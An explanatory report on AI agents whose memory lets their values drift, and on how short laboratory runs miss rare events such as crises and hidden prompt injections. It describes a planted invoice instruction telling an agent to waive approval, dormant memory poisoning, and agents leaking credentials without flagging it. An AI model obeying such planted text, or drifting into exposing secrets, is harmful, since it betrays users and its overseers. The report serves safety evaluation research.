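# Rare triggering events in compressed AI deployments: what short runs miss and how oversampling can restore it

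## What a compressed run is and which events it drops

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as an email account or a file system, so it can carry out tasks as well as answer questions. For most of the history of these systems, developers trained a model, fixed its weights (the numbers that training adjusts to shape the model's behaviour), tested it for safety and released it. Users therefore always had the same model that developers had tested. Many agents now carry something over from one task to the next, so their behaviour, and possibly their values, can shift while they work.

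A compressed run is a laboratory run that stands in for a much longer deployment. Researchers use compressed runs because they rarely have time to watch an agent for, say, six months to see whether its values change. A shorter run has to leave some events out, and the easiest to leave out are rare ones, such as a user in crisis, an extreme demand or a hostile encounter. If such events cause a large share of lasting change, the agent will look more stable in the laboratory than it is in use.

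### How an agent changes after release

The most common mechanism is persistent memory, the records that an agent writes in one task and reads in later ones. *DriftGuard* (2026), a proposal for detecting corrupted memories, describes such memory as a standard component of agents in production. The weights stay fixed, but the model acts differently because it reads different text first. *DRIFTLENS* (2026) reports medium-to-large shifts in how models reason about open-ended questions once they can read stored facts about the user. A more radical mechanism updates the weights themselves based on what happens in deployment.

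Continual learning here means updating an agent during deployment by either route. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) uses the term only for weight updates, because a developer can delete a harmful document but has no reliable way to remove a harmful pattern from the weights. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, uses it more broadly and sorts systems by whether the change is in the text of the current session, which disappears when the session ends, in an external store that later sessions can read, or in the weights.

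Much of this learning is harmless. An agent that learns an office's filing system only gets better at its job. Value drift is a change over time in what an agent prioritises or will refuse, not just in how well it performs. The Oxford post gives the example of an imaginary coding assistant that drifts without anyone attacking it. Users sometimes object when it refuses a request, and most of those who object turn out to have a legitimate purpose. The assistant learns that giving way is usually fine, and over thousands of conversations it becomes less likely to refuse.

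In *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a 2026 sequence of posts, Subramani, Arike and colleagues propose three ways that goals and values could change. The first is loss of control over generalization. Developers can choose a model's training tasks and discard those that teach bad habits, but an agent that learns on the job is trained on whatever work arrives. The results can be hard to foresee. For example, Pacchiardi and colleagues describe a model that began to mention goblins more often after its developers rewarded a "Nerdy" conversational personality. The second is value systematization, Richard Ngo's term for an agent coming to treat its earlier values as special cases of a simpler and broader principle, as when a person with ordinary moral views becomes a utilitarian. The third is memetic spread, in which copies of an agent pass goals to one another through a shared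 memory or shared weight updates.

These are arguments, not findings. The fourth post of the sequence, *Angles of attack for continual learning safety*, acknowledges that language models largely do not yet have continual learning in a strong sense. It also gives reasons to doubt the second pathway. Agents may reflect only on their strategies and never on their highest goals, or alignment training may leave them with motivations that survive the reflection.

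Still, the pathways differ in how often an event must occur to have an effect. Poor generalization from everyday work develops through repetition, as with the coding assistant, while value systematization may need only one triggering event. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, the third post, lists four possible triggers: a conflict between the agent's goals, developers asking the agent to reflect, a situation in which human preferences are poorly defined, and a shift in the agent's basic picture of the world. A single user message can create a goal conflict or a situation where preferences are unclear. With persistent memory, the agent's conclusion remains after the conversation ends, and a shared memory would pass it to copies that never saw the message. If this is right, a laboratory run made up of ordinary tasks could catch a gradual decline in refusals but miss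 an abrupt reordering of priorities. Experiments are needed to test whether single events do change agents permanently.

### Trajectories instead of snapshots

A safety test at release examines the agent in only one internal state. Pacchiardi and colleagues model an agent's output to an input x as a random draw from a distribution p(· | z, x), where z is the agent's internal state, including its memories, its weights, and any earlier inputs and outputs it retains. In a frozen system z never changes, so the results of a test at release also hold later. In a system that learns, each task can change z, and the agent may answer the same question differently in month five. Two copies of one agent with different users will also drift apart.

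They conclude that evaluators should study trajectories, the paths that behaviour takes as experience accumulates. They want evaluators to build sandboxes in which an agent works through many sessions, and to suspend its learning at regular intervals to test it. Evaluators would use the results to map the behaviour that the system can reach and to forecast how a given copy's behaviour will develop. Chan makes a related complaint in *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, a talk at ICML 2026, that many techniques for evaluation and alignment assume a single static base model.

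Bad behaviour can increase over a deployment because the agent's memory has grown or because its inputs have changed, and plotting it against time does not separate the two causes. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) ran an email agent through 1,867 messages from one Enron mailbox, covering twenty months of the company's slide towards collapse. Safety violations accumulated over the months even for a version of the agent with no memory, because the mail had become more sensitive. To isolate the effect of memory, the study froze copies of the agent's memory at several points, tested the agent with each copy on the same fixed questions without letting it record them, and compared the answers with those of the memoryless version. A fixed question or task of this kind is called a probe. The agents with memory still did worse than the memoryless version, and the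 gap tended to widen with exposure. The violations were mostly leaked information and unauthorised commitments, which are not value drift, but the same method can be used to study value drift.

One reason to use a laboratory instead of following real deployments is that nobody can rerun a real deployment. Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) note in *CLaaS* that an agent meets each real scenario once, because the world does not reset. An event has caused a lasting change if, after many further ordinary tasks, the agent still differs from the agent in a matched run without the event. Only a laboratory can supply that matched run.

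Laboratory testing has its own weakness, which Pacchiardi and colleagues describe using attractors, a concept from dynamical systems theory. An attractor is a region of a system's state space into which nearby paths settle, and a system may have several. If every sandbox run settles into a benign attractor, the agent may be well behaved everywhere, or rare sequences of inputs might send it to a worse one. The runs look the same in both cases. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider such behaviour plausible for learning AI systems but leave its frequency as an empirical question.

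### An invented agent and three kinds of event

In an invented example, an agent with fixed weights works for a housing association. It answers tenants, books repairs, checks contractors' invoices and keeps notes that it reads in later tasks. It handles 200 tasks a day for 180 days, or 36,000 in all. The researchers have the budget to run 1,200 tasks, which is one-thirtieth of the total and equal to six days' work.

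The 36,000 tasks include a few triggering events, which are single occurrences in an agent's experience that may start a change in its values, though most probably won't. An event's base rate is how often it occurs in real deployment, per task or per deployment. Three kinds of triggering event matter here.

- An unusual user demand. On the evening before an inspection a manager tells the agent to backdate forty gas-safety records and adds that colleagues will lose their jobs if it refuses. Obedience, honesty and concern for the staff now point in different directions.
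- A crisis. At two in the morning a tenant with an eviction notice writes that he sees no reason to go on living. The agent's instructions cover rent and repairs.
- An adversarial encounter. A contractor's invoice contains a line of white text that tells the agent to record that this sender's invoices need no approval. The agent saves the note and nothing else happens that day. *DriftGuard* cites attacks of this general sort, in which an attacker plants a memory through a single tool call or leaves instructions that lie dormant until a later session.

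### Four ways to shorten a deployment

The compression method that changes a deployment least is to cut idle time. If the agent needs two minutes for each task, it works less than seven hours a day and waits for the rest. A laboratory can skip the waiting and present all 36,000 tasks in order, which keeps every rare event. But 36,000 tasks at two minutes each still take 50 days, and researchers cannot split the work among parallel copies when each task may depend on notes from the one before. *EMIP* (2026), a platform for experiments in the game Minecraft, has the same limit because researchers can speed up the simulated world but not the language models' responses.

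So they keep only a sample of the tasks. In a random sample of one in thirty, each event, common or rare, has one chance in thirty of being included. Nine thousand repair requests become about 300, which is plenty, but three crises most likely become none. Few samples are purely random. For *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a test set from three months of logs on the Chinese video platform Kuaishou. They grouped users into clusters, kept the user nearest the centre of each cluster, and removed interactions that a model flagged as harmful. These choices are reasonable for their purpose, but in a study of drift they would discard unusual users and abusive messages before the run began.

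Length limits also drop events. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) describes replays of real work sessions in which a simulated user replaces the real one. In the harder set, a tenth of the original sessions ran to about 65 user turns or more, but each replay stops at 30. The replays therefore miss anything a user does only late in a long session, such as after an hour of frustration.

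A third method is to summarise history. The researchers run some stretches in full and replace the others with a digest, which they place in the agent's memory. A rare event survives if the writer of the digest included it. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) explain in *Your Agents Are Aging Too* that summaries are unreliable for details that seldom come up, because the writer must choose what to keep before anyone knows which facts later tasks will need. Even if a good digest includes the event, the agent only reads an entry such as "Tenant in distress, referred to helpline". It never goes through the exchange, weighs its priorities or writes its own note about what it decided.

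The last method is to have a language model write the tasks, which is cheap and can produce a deployment of any length. Zhu and colleagues used a program to assemble timelines of 50 to 200 sessions from a library that a language model helped them write. They planted facts at known points so that they could check what the agent's memory had lost. But when language models simulate typical users, they make them too typical and too easy for the agent to deal with. Chen and colleagues found that simulated users converge on a positive average person who is too active and too polite, and that the models struggle to play a dissatisfied customer who turns hostile. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports that 29% of real customers' turns were short, compared with 1% of those GPT-4o wrote, and that real customers used more accusatory language.

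*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compares 24 simulators with 5,000 real conversations for each of two tasks, coding and writing. It sorts users' behaviour into 500 clusters and computes the forward KL divergence, a sum over clusters of P log(P/Q), where P is a cluster's share among real users and Q its share among simulated ones. The divergence grows when simulators fail to do what real users do. The best simulator scored 0.26 on coding, compared with 0.025 between two sets of real users.

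That gap is large, but rare behaviour barely affects the measure. If something occurs in one real conversation in a thousand and a simulator produces it a tenth as often as it should, it adds 0.001 × ln 10, or about 0.002, to the total. A simulator could close nearly the whole gap and still never produce the message about the gas-safety records.

Better generators add variety. In a 60-day simulation, *E2Sim* (Gong, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tracked a user's changing goals and surroundings and produced fewer near-duplicate actions than four simpler generators. Rare events are a harder problem. *Beyond the Norm* (Gu, Zhang and Wang, 2025), a survey of synthetic data for extremes such as market crashes and disasters, reviews specialised training and sampling methods for capturing them. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) adds that user simulations are poor at revealing risks that are absent from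 the models' own training data.

If researchers repeat the run with thirty independent random samples, those samples will together contain, on average, as many crises as the full deployment did. Thirty runs from a generator that never writes a crisis will contain none, and no calculation on those runs can reveal the omission.

### Rare events and rare outputs

Rare behaviour can mean a rare event or a rare output. A rare event is something unusual in the agent's input, an improbable x in the notation above, and it matters here because it may change the agent's state z. A rare output is an improbable draw from p(· | z, x) while z stays the same. For example, a model that refuses a request 998 times in 1,000 complies the other two times because it samples its responses at random.

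Suppose that on task 900 the housing agent approves an invoice that it should have passed to a human. The white-text instruction may have entered its notes on task 640, or the agent may always have made this mistake occasionally. To find out, the researchers restore the agent's memory from before and after task 640 and give each copy the same invoice a thousand times, saving nothing to memory. Two approvals from each copy would point to a rare output, while two from the earlier copy and sixty from the later one would mean that the agent had changed. Researchers can find rare outputs by testing a fixed copy many more times, without running a deployment, but testing the earlier copy on ordinary invoices will never expose a change that hasn't happened yet.

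Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a version of this check into their scoring. They attributed a violation to memory only if the agent with memory behaved unsafely, the matched agent without memory behaved safely, and they could trace the unsafe content to something in the memory store. Tracing is necessary because a single pair of runs could differ by chance.

In an agent with memory, the two can also combine, because the agent's own output may become a record that later tasks take as input. In one of Al-Tawaha and colleagues' illustrative cases, a developer's assistant writes itself a note on how to run a health check, finds the note in a later session, follows it and exposes credentials. An agent can therefore generate its own triggering event, because an improbable answer that a frozen model would lose at the end of a session can stay in the agent's notes and affect its behavior for months.

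## Do single events change an agent for good?

Putting rare events back into a compressed run takes effort, which is worthwhile only if the events change how the agent behaves afterwards. If the housing agent answers the tenant's two-in-the-morning message badly and then works exactly as it did before, researchers still need a safety test that includes such a message, but they can run it on a fixed copy of the agent.

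### Slow accumulation or a sudden break

Tallam (2026) argues in *Layered Mutability* that the main danger with agents that can modify themselves is slow drift, in which many small updates, each reasonable on its own, add up to behaviour that nobody approved. On this gradual view, no step contains an anomaly for a monitor to catch. The coding assistant that learns to give way is an example. On the event-driven view, one unusual event causes much of the change, as when a conflict between goals leads an agent to reorder its priorities.

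Researchers can estimate gradual change by extrapolating from 1,200 ordinary tasks, but if a change begins with a crisis, a run without one gives them no data on that change to extrapolate from.

A rough model shows how strongly a rare event would have to affect an agent to account for much of the change in its values. Suppose each ordinary task shifts some measure of those values by a small amount g, each crisis shifts it by s, and the shifts add up. Over 36,000 tasks and three crises, the total shift is 36,000g + 3s. The crises account for half of the total if s = 12,000g, which means that each crisis has the effect of 60 days of ordinary work. They account for a tenth if each has the effect of about a week's work, and for less than 1% if each has the effect of 100 tasks, or half a day's work.

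These thresholds assume that every ordinary task pushes in the same direction. If the directions are random, most of the pushes cancel, and the typical net movement after n tasks is g√n, or about 190g for 36,000 tasks. Three crises that push the same way would then match the net effect of all the ordinary tasks if each pushed only as hard as 63 of them combined in one direction. So the case for restoring rare events depends partly on how strong they are and partly on whether ordinary tasks push the agent consistently one way.

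The shape of a change over time does not show whether a single event caused it. Tallam describes a cascade in which a change to an agent's description of itself alters what it notices, then what it stores in memory, and then how it behaves. An agent might write one note during a crisis, read it in hundreds of later tasks and keep adding notes that agree with it. The change would look gradual on a graph, although it would never have started without the crisis. Only a matched run without the event can distinguish this from a gradual change that would have happened anyway.

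### What ordinary work does on its own

The best evidence for the gradual view comes from Al-Tawaha and colleagues, whose agents faced no attacker. Besides the Enron mail, the researchers used two invented workloads of about 4,000 interactions each. In one, an assistant at a medical practice handled prescription refills, laboratory results and appointments for 13 patients with overlapping histories. In the other, an assistant to a university registrar handled waivers and graduation requests over six semesters. They tested each of eight memory designs with the same 40 probes after every 200 interactions.

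The share of probes on which memory caused a violation typically rose as the history grew. Memory designs that search the whole history by meaning, or that store summaries, reached 0.3 to 0.5 on the invented workloads. A design that favours recent exchanges often stayed between 0.1 and 0.2, however long the history grew. Rates were lower on the Enron mail, but the designs ranked similarly. Most of the rise therefore depends on how far back an agent's memory reaches, and the rise is small for an agent that looks only at recent exchanges.

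These rates do not estimate how often violations happen in use. To make the effect easier to see, the researchers built one probe set from harmless questions on which at least one design had already failed in a pilot. A second, randomly drawn set showed the same upward trend at a lower level. A language model judged whether each answer was unsafe and agreed with human annotators on about 91% of 855 cases.

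The researchers also shuffled the interactions, keeping the length of the history fixed, to test whether order mattered. Shuffling in blocks of 50 largely preserved the rise. Shuffling individual interactions also preserved it for several designs, but the rate dropped substantially for one that organises memory as a tree. They conclude that accumulated content is the main cause and order a secondary one.

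This fits the gradual view but doesn't prove it. Shuffling moves records around but deletes none, so if a few unusual records had caused most of the violations, they would still be in the memory. Testing this would require removing the records most often behind the violations and checking whether the curve still rises.

Another experiment, on the platforms OpenClaw and SecLaw, comes closer to isolating accumulation. On both platforms, an agent works inside a developer's computer and keeps its memory in plain text files. In each of 20 probes, the memory held a note the agent had written describing a workflow that could expose passwords or other credentials. The researchers kept the note fixed and varied only the amount of routine, unrelated developer conversation around it, from none to 20,000 tokens (words or parts of words). They used unique strings as the credentials, so they could detect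 a leak by searching for the string, without a judge.

In all seven combinations of model and platform, the agents leaked credentials more often as the routine material grew. GPT-5.4's leak rate levelled off at 0.10 on OpenClaw but reached 0.30 on SecLaw. No agent flagged the behaviour as unsafe. Al-Tawaha and colleagues suggest that a longer memory may dilute the agent's safety instructions, and that routine talk about configurations may make credentials look like ordinary material.

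The credentials test comes closer to showing value drift than the office workloads, because the same note led to less cautious behaviour as the agent's memory grew. But care with passwords is only a small part of what an agent prioritises or refuses to do.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues also explain how a rare input can expose a change that it did not cause. They split each violation into a precondition, which is stored content that would do harm in the wrong context, and a later input that brings the content back. Months of routine work can create the precondition, and then one odd question reveals it. A compressed run that drops odd questions would miss this failure even if the gradual view were correct. The remedy is simple in that case, though, because researchers can ask the odd question as a probe without changing the run.

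### Personality scores after a life event

The closest evidence for the event-driven view comes from personality tests. Psychologists have long studied whether events such as divorce or job loss change people, usually with questionnaires on the "Big Five" traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness. Two groups have adapted this method to language models.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Personas Grow?*, wrote 100 personas, each with a gender, a world region and a short description of the person's behavior. A model played each persona and answered a 44-item questionnaire that scores every trait from 1 to 5. It then read about one of 11 life events, wrote a first-person reflection on it, and answered the questionnaire again. The main analysis covered 11 models.

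Scores can also move by chance, so the researchers had eight models take the questionnaire twice with no event in between. The average score moved by 0.025 to 0.080 points. With an event and a reflection, it moved by 0.100 to 0.237 points, 1.6 to 9 times as much as for the same model without an event. New wordings of the same events produced similar patterns.

A single event shifts how a model describes itself by more than noise. But the shifts matched the events poorly. Personas changed about as often on traits that an event is not known to affect in people as on traits that it is. Human studies give a definite direction for 27 pairs of event and trait, and the models as a group matched it in 14. For example, people tend to become less conscientious after they retire, but every model predicted that they would become more conscientious.

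Wang and colleagues also compared the size of the shifts with those seen in people. A major life event typically moves a person's trait by 0.05 to 0.20 standard deviations, which they convert to 0.035 to 0.14 points on the questionnaire. Only 11% to 16% of each model's responses fell within that range. Most of the others shifted in the wrong direction or by less than a person's would, though 10% to 32% shifted by more. The personas also reacted much more alike than people do.

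If losing a job or having a child shifts the average person's traits by at most a fifth of a standard deviation, the analogy with people gives little support to the view that a single bad experience can transform an agent. But the analogy is loose, because people forget or reinterpret experiences over the years, while an agent may keep the exact text of its reflection and reread it in each new task.

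The effects lasted at least briefly. After three turns of unrelated dialogue, between 63% and 85% of the scores that had clearly moved were still on the same side of the baseline. The two models whose scores moved most, InternLM3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, retained the least. Three turns is very short compared with the housing agent's 200 tasks a day, and the event was still in the conversation, where the model could reread it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their test covers far less time than the years over which psychologists follow people.

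The result most relevant to values comes from ten concrete decisions that eight models made before and after the events. The correlation between the change in a persona's trait scores and the change in its decisions ranged from 0.003 to 0.105, where 1 is perfect agreement. Its confidence interval excluded zero for only three of the eight models. A model can therefore describe its character differently after an event and still make nearly the same choices. Researchers who measure drift by asking an agent about itself may record a change that does not appear in its work.

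*PTCBENCH* (Yu, Ma et al., 2026) reports much larger shifts. The study tested four models and two agent frameworks under six life events and six locations, using a questionnaire that scores each trait out of 60. After a divorce, GPT-4o-mini's extraversion fell by 10.3 points and its neuroticism rose by 11.6. The AutoGen framework lost 16 to 18 points of conscientiousness after unemployment or graduation. The paper concludes that effect sizes in language models often exceed those in humans by an order of magnitude.

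The two studies use different scales. *PTCBENCH* measures each trait with twelve questions scored from 1 to 5, so a fall of 10.3 points is about 0.86 per question. That is several times the average shift in *Do AI Personas Grow?*, although this compares one of the larger single results with an average.

Much of the remaining gap probably comes from the design. In *PTCBENCH*, the instructions for each question tell the model to consider its situation, for example that it has recently lost its job. The scores therefore measure how a model answers while it is being reminded of the event, not what remains when the reminders stop. The comparison with people also depends on how one combines the traits. For divorce, Claude Sonnet 4's average coefficient was 0.071, close to the human 0.051, even though the model lost more than 12 points on each of two traits. Rises and falls may cancel in the average.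 Yu and colleagues describe the human comparison as qualitative.

### Removing the cause and checking what remains

A stricter test of whether an effect lasts is to remove its cause. Tallam did this with an agent's self-description, which the agent reads before every task. The original version asked for careful answers that acknowledged uncertainty, and the edited one asked for short, decisive answers. While the edited version was in place, the agent, which ran on GPT-4.1-mini, repeatedly dealt with users who preferred speed and confidence, and it could store those exchanges in memory. Tallam then restored the original description, kept the memory, and gave the agent five ambiguous tasks, such as deciding whether to roll out a security patch on incomplete data.

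A second model scored the answers for decisive style. The agent scored 2.0 before any change, 7.0 under the edited description with memory, and 5.4 after Tallam restored the original description. About two-thirds of the shift therefore remained, since (5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68. The restored agent also matched its own description less closely than before, with that score falling from 7.0 to 3.6.

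The experiment can't show that a single event, the edit, caused the lasting change, because the agent also met a series of users who rewarded speed, and no condition exposes an agent with the original description to the same users. Reversing the edit did not reverse the change, which fits the event-driven view, but the users' preferences might have produced the score of 5.4 without any edit. If so, the change came gradually from repeated feedback. The experiment is also small, with five tasks and one family of models, and it relies on a model as judge.

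Tallam's follow-up pilot removed the judge and added a second family of models, testing GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 on ten tasks with a fixed memory of 50 technical questions and answers unrelated to the tasks. It measured how far each answer was in meaning from the unedited agent's answer, instead of scoring style. By that measure, the proportion of the shift that remained after the restoration was 0.78 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.80 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

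Those ratios are hard to interpret because almost any change to what a model reads might shift its wording by a similar amount. For GPT-4o-mini, answers under the edited description without any memory were 0.153 away from the original answers, and answers under the restored description with memory were 0.149 away. The pilot has no condition that restores the description and also clears the memory, so, as Tallam acknowledges, its results could reflect either a lasting effect or ordinary sensitivity to context. It also has no equivalent of Wang and colleagues' no-event retest. The original answers are at distance zero from themselves by construction, so the pilot doesn't measure how far apart two answers from the same unedited agent would be.

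Zhu and colleagues followed an agent for longer after an event, but the event was imposed from outside rather than encountered in the agent's work. They call these lifecycle events. They distinguish aging that accumulates as an agent's memory fills from aging that a discrete change sets off. In their main experiment on such changes, they replaced the agent's language model at session 30 of 50 and compared the facts still in memory at session 50 with those in a paired run that kept the original model.

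The result depended almost entirely on the design of the memory. Replacing the model did almost no harm when the agent kept raw records or extracted items and searched them, but it could have a large effect in either direction when the model regularly rewrote its own memory. After the switch, one pair of Claude models lost an additional 64% of the stored facts, while an agent that began with GPT-4o-mini and managed its own notes kept 21 percentage points more than its control. How the new model rewrote its memory mattered more than its general ability, and a stronger model could lose more.

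This is a good design for measuring lasting effects, but the new model stayed in place for the remaining twenty sessions and kept rewriting the memory, whereas a tenant's message arrives once. Another limit is that the study measured recall of facts. The point about memory still applies, since a model that rewrites its notes can make a loss permanent. Rewriting can also turn a single case into a rule. In an example from Al-Tawaha and colleagues, a summary merged two employees' severance payments of £15,000 and £25,000 into a range for European staff, and the agent then told a third employee to expect £20,000. Similarly, a housing agent's record that a manager once insisted on backdating safety certificates might become a general note that managers may authorise backdating.

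### A jump in a working deployment

Unlike laboratory studies, which can introduce an event on purpose, real deployments show whether change comes in jumps when nobody has arranged it. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied a voice-and-video agent that conducts live job interviews for a recruitment firm. Human reviewers scored 2,611 of its interviews, in 14 batches between March and August 2026, on criteria such as latency, coherence and conversation structure. One reviewer was much stricter than another, so Zhang and Esposito estimated each reviewer's severity from the batches that both had scored and adjusted the scores to remove it.

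The adjusted score rose by 0.53 standard deviations over the period, and three production changes the firm made might explain the rise. To check, Zhang and Esposito fitted a model in which the agent's true reliability drifts from week to week, then let it jump at chosen dates and estimated how much drift remained. Allowing jumps at the three production changes hardly reduced the estimated drift. Adding a jump in late May reduced the estimate to zero, although with 14 batches its upper limit was still 0.151 standard deviations a week. The largest jump was 0.34 standard deviations, between the batches of 21 May and 1 June, seven weeks after the last production change.

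Nobody knows what caused the late-May jump. The firm may have changed a setting without recording it, the company that supplies the underlying model may have updated it under the same name, or different kinds of candidates may have arrived. The stricter reviewer also joined on 21 May. The adjustment should remove that effect, and the score still rises when only the reviewer who was present throughout is counted, but the timing leaves some doubt. The rate of critical failures changed more gradually than the score.

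The study measures reliability, which improved, and no one has linked the jump to anything the agent experienced, so it does not support the event-driven view of values. It does show that a working system can change abruptly with no entry in the change log. The method would also work in drift studies. Researchers who have an agent's probe scores at regular checkpoints can let the fitted line jump at the task where a known event occurred and see how much movement remains unexplained. If the gradual view is right, the jump should explain very little of the movement.

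### The experiment that is still missing

A direct test would give an agent with persistent memory one rare event early in a long run, then check for a lasting change in its priorities and refusals. None of the studies described here does this. Wang and colleagues waited three turns, Zhu and colleagues waited twenty sessions but counted facts, and Al-Tawaha and colleagues varied the amount of ordinary history without singling out any event. Security research adds a reason to run the test. In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) warns that a planted memory can influence an unrelated session weeks later with no detectable anomaly. This suggests that the memory's influence could outlast a correction that leaves the stored record in place.

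Until someone tests this directly, the design of an agent's memory is the best guide to whether a single event could have a lasting effect. Suppose a housing agent deals with a suicidal tenant on task 9,000 and writes a note about its decision. If the agent's weights are fixed and its memory keeps only recent exchanges, the note soon disappears and the event has no obvious way to change later behaviour. If the agent instead searches its notes for similar cases, it will mostly retrieve this one when another tenant is in distress, which is rare. The effect may then last but be limited to those cases, unless the search is loose enough to retrieve the note during unrelated work.

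The event affects far more tasks if the agent adds the note to a file that it reads before every task, or if a summary adds it to the agent's standing instructions. The agent would then read the lesson of that one night in each of the remaining 27,000 tasks. In the rough model above, each reading would need to move the agent less than half as much as an ordinary task does for the event to equal 12,000 ordinary tasks. Researchers can find out which kind of memory they have by tracing one test note through the system before they pay for long runs.

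## Estimating how often events occur and how many a short run will miss

Even if an agent's memory could preserve the effect of one bad night, a laboratory run can't show that effect unless such a night occurs during the run. The chance of that depends on the event's base rate and the number of tasks. The calculation takes one line, but finding a usable base rate takes more work.

### Listing events and counting them

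Researchers can start by asking the housing association staff who did the job before the agent which messages worried them most. They can also search the old inbox for messages that fit the triggers Subramani, Arike and colleagues propose, such as a conflict between goals. Incident reports from other organisations add events the association has not yet seen.

An incident report shows that a kind of event happens, but not how often, because it leaves out uneventful tasks. Scattered reports had described websites that hide instructions for AI systems to read, like the white text in the contractor's invoice. To estimate how common these attacks are, *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) compiled 3,963 telltale phrases from those reports and earlier research and searched 1.2 billion web addresses for them. The search found 27,860 matches, and review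 confirmed 12,075 of them as injections. Typical false matches were tutorials and source-code examples.

False matches are a general problem with rare events. OpenAI compares detecting mental-health crises to medical testing, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones if the disease affects one person in 10,000. Suppose the housing association has 60,000 old messages, five of them from tenants in crisis. A classifier that catches all five but also flags one ordinary message in 1,000 will produce about 65 flags. Counting the flags would overstate the rate thirteenfold, but a person can read all 65 messages in an afternoon and count the real crises.

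Five crises in 60,000 messages is a rate of 1 in 12,000, which is the assumed rate for the housing agent in the rest of this report. This rate is uncertain even if every crisis was detected. The usual 95% interval around a count of five is 1.6 to 11.7, so the true rate could be anywhere from 1 in 37,000 to 1 in 5,100, and the expected number of crises in a deployment of 36,000 tasks could be anywhere from one to seven.

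### Published rates and their units

An organisation without old logs has to rely on published rates, which use different units. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports rates by weekly user and by message. About 0.07% of users active in a given week and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The figures were 0.15% and 0.05% for suicide, and 0.15% and 0.03% for heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

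Treating the weekly user figure as a rate per message would overestimate psychosis and mania by a factor of seven. The suicide figures also use different definitions. The user figure covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. OpenAI warns that all these estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used Claude models to rate 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. They looked for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Exchanges with severe potential to distort beliefs, such as an assistant confirming a delusion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Anthropic gives rates of 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions.

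Those three rates depend on both what the user brought and how the assistant replied, so they partly measure bad outputs. The study's rate for severe vulnerability, which covers users in acute crisis, was about 1 in 300 conversations. This is closer to a base rate for an event because it describes only the user.

The classifier agreed with human raters to within one severity level more than 95% of the time, which is a loose standard for a rare category. Moderate vulnerability was about six times as common as severe, so misrating just 5% of moderate cases as severe would inflate the severe count by about 30%.

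Khodayari and colleagues confirmed 12,075 hostile injections on 9,676 web pages, or about 1 page in 124,000. Many were hardly attacks. The most common template, across all the sources they searched, was an instruction to return random numbers, and thousands of others were meant to protect a site's content or detect bots. When they tested models on such pages, compliance was highest, at 8%, among smaller models reading plain text.

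The last column of this table treats every published unit as if it were one of the housing agent's tasks.

| Event | Published rate | Unit | Expected in 36,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania (OpenAI) | 1 in 10,000 | message | 3.6 |
| Suicidal thoughts or intent (OpenAI) | 1 in 2,000 | message | 18 |
| Severe vulnerability (Sharma and colleagues) | 1 in 300 | conversation | 120 |
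| Page with hidden instructions (Khodayari and colleagues) | 1 in 124,000 | web page | 0.3 |

The rates in the three rows about people in distress differ by a factor of more than thirty, partly because the definitions differ and partly because some rates are per message and others per conversation, which holds many messages. The populations also differ from the association's tenants, who mostly write about boilers. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential for distortion in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle but in under 1% of those on software, so an average over all of a chatbot's users is a poor guide to the rate for an agent with one narrow job. The web figure is the least applicable, because contractors' invoices differ from random web pages. Published rates can show whether an estimate is absurd, but the final estimate should come from the organisation's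 own logs.

Rates also change during a deployment. Google scanned successive snapshots of a public web archive and found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. If that growth continued, the rate would rise by about 74% over the housing agent's 180 days. Sharma and colleagues found that potentially distorting conversations became more common in user-submitted feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, but they could not tell whether behaviour had changed or only the kind of user who submits feedback.

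### What a run of 1,200 tasks will contain

Suppose each task independently has the same small probability p of being a crisis. The number of crises in n tasks then closely follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ = np, and the probability of no crises is about e^(−λ).

With p = 1/12,000, the full deployment of 36,000 tasks has λ = 3, so the chance of at least one crisis is 1 − e^(−3), or 95%. The compressed run of 1,200 tasks has λ = 0.1, which lowers the chance to 1 − e^(−0.1), or 9.5%, so more than nine in ten such runs will contain no crisis.

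Repeating the run raises the chance of seeing at least one crisis, but slowly. After k runs that chance is 1 − e^(−0.1k), which reaches 95% at k = 30. Thirty runs of 1,200 tasks total 36,000 tasks, as many as the whole deployment, although the researchers can do the runs in parallel.

Researchers also need more than one run containing a crisis to study its effect. To get ten such runs to compare with runs without a crisis, they will need about 105 runs on average. That is 126,000 tasks, three and a half times as many as in the full deployment they were trying to avoid running.

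A compressed run will still contain some rare events, because there are many kinds. If fifty kinds of unusual event each occur once in 12,000 tasks, the full deployment will include about 47 of those kinds and a compressed run about five, which will vary from run to run. Two runs may therefore diverge because only one included a threat from a landlord's solicitor, and a researcher who averages the results will treat the difference as noise.

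### Events that nobody has seen, and events that come in groups

If an event that researchers worry about occurs at rate p per task, a log of n tasks will contain no examples of it with probability about e^(−np). This probability falls to 5% when np is about 3, since ln 20 ≈ 2.996. So after n tasks without the event, researchers can be 95% confident that its rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

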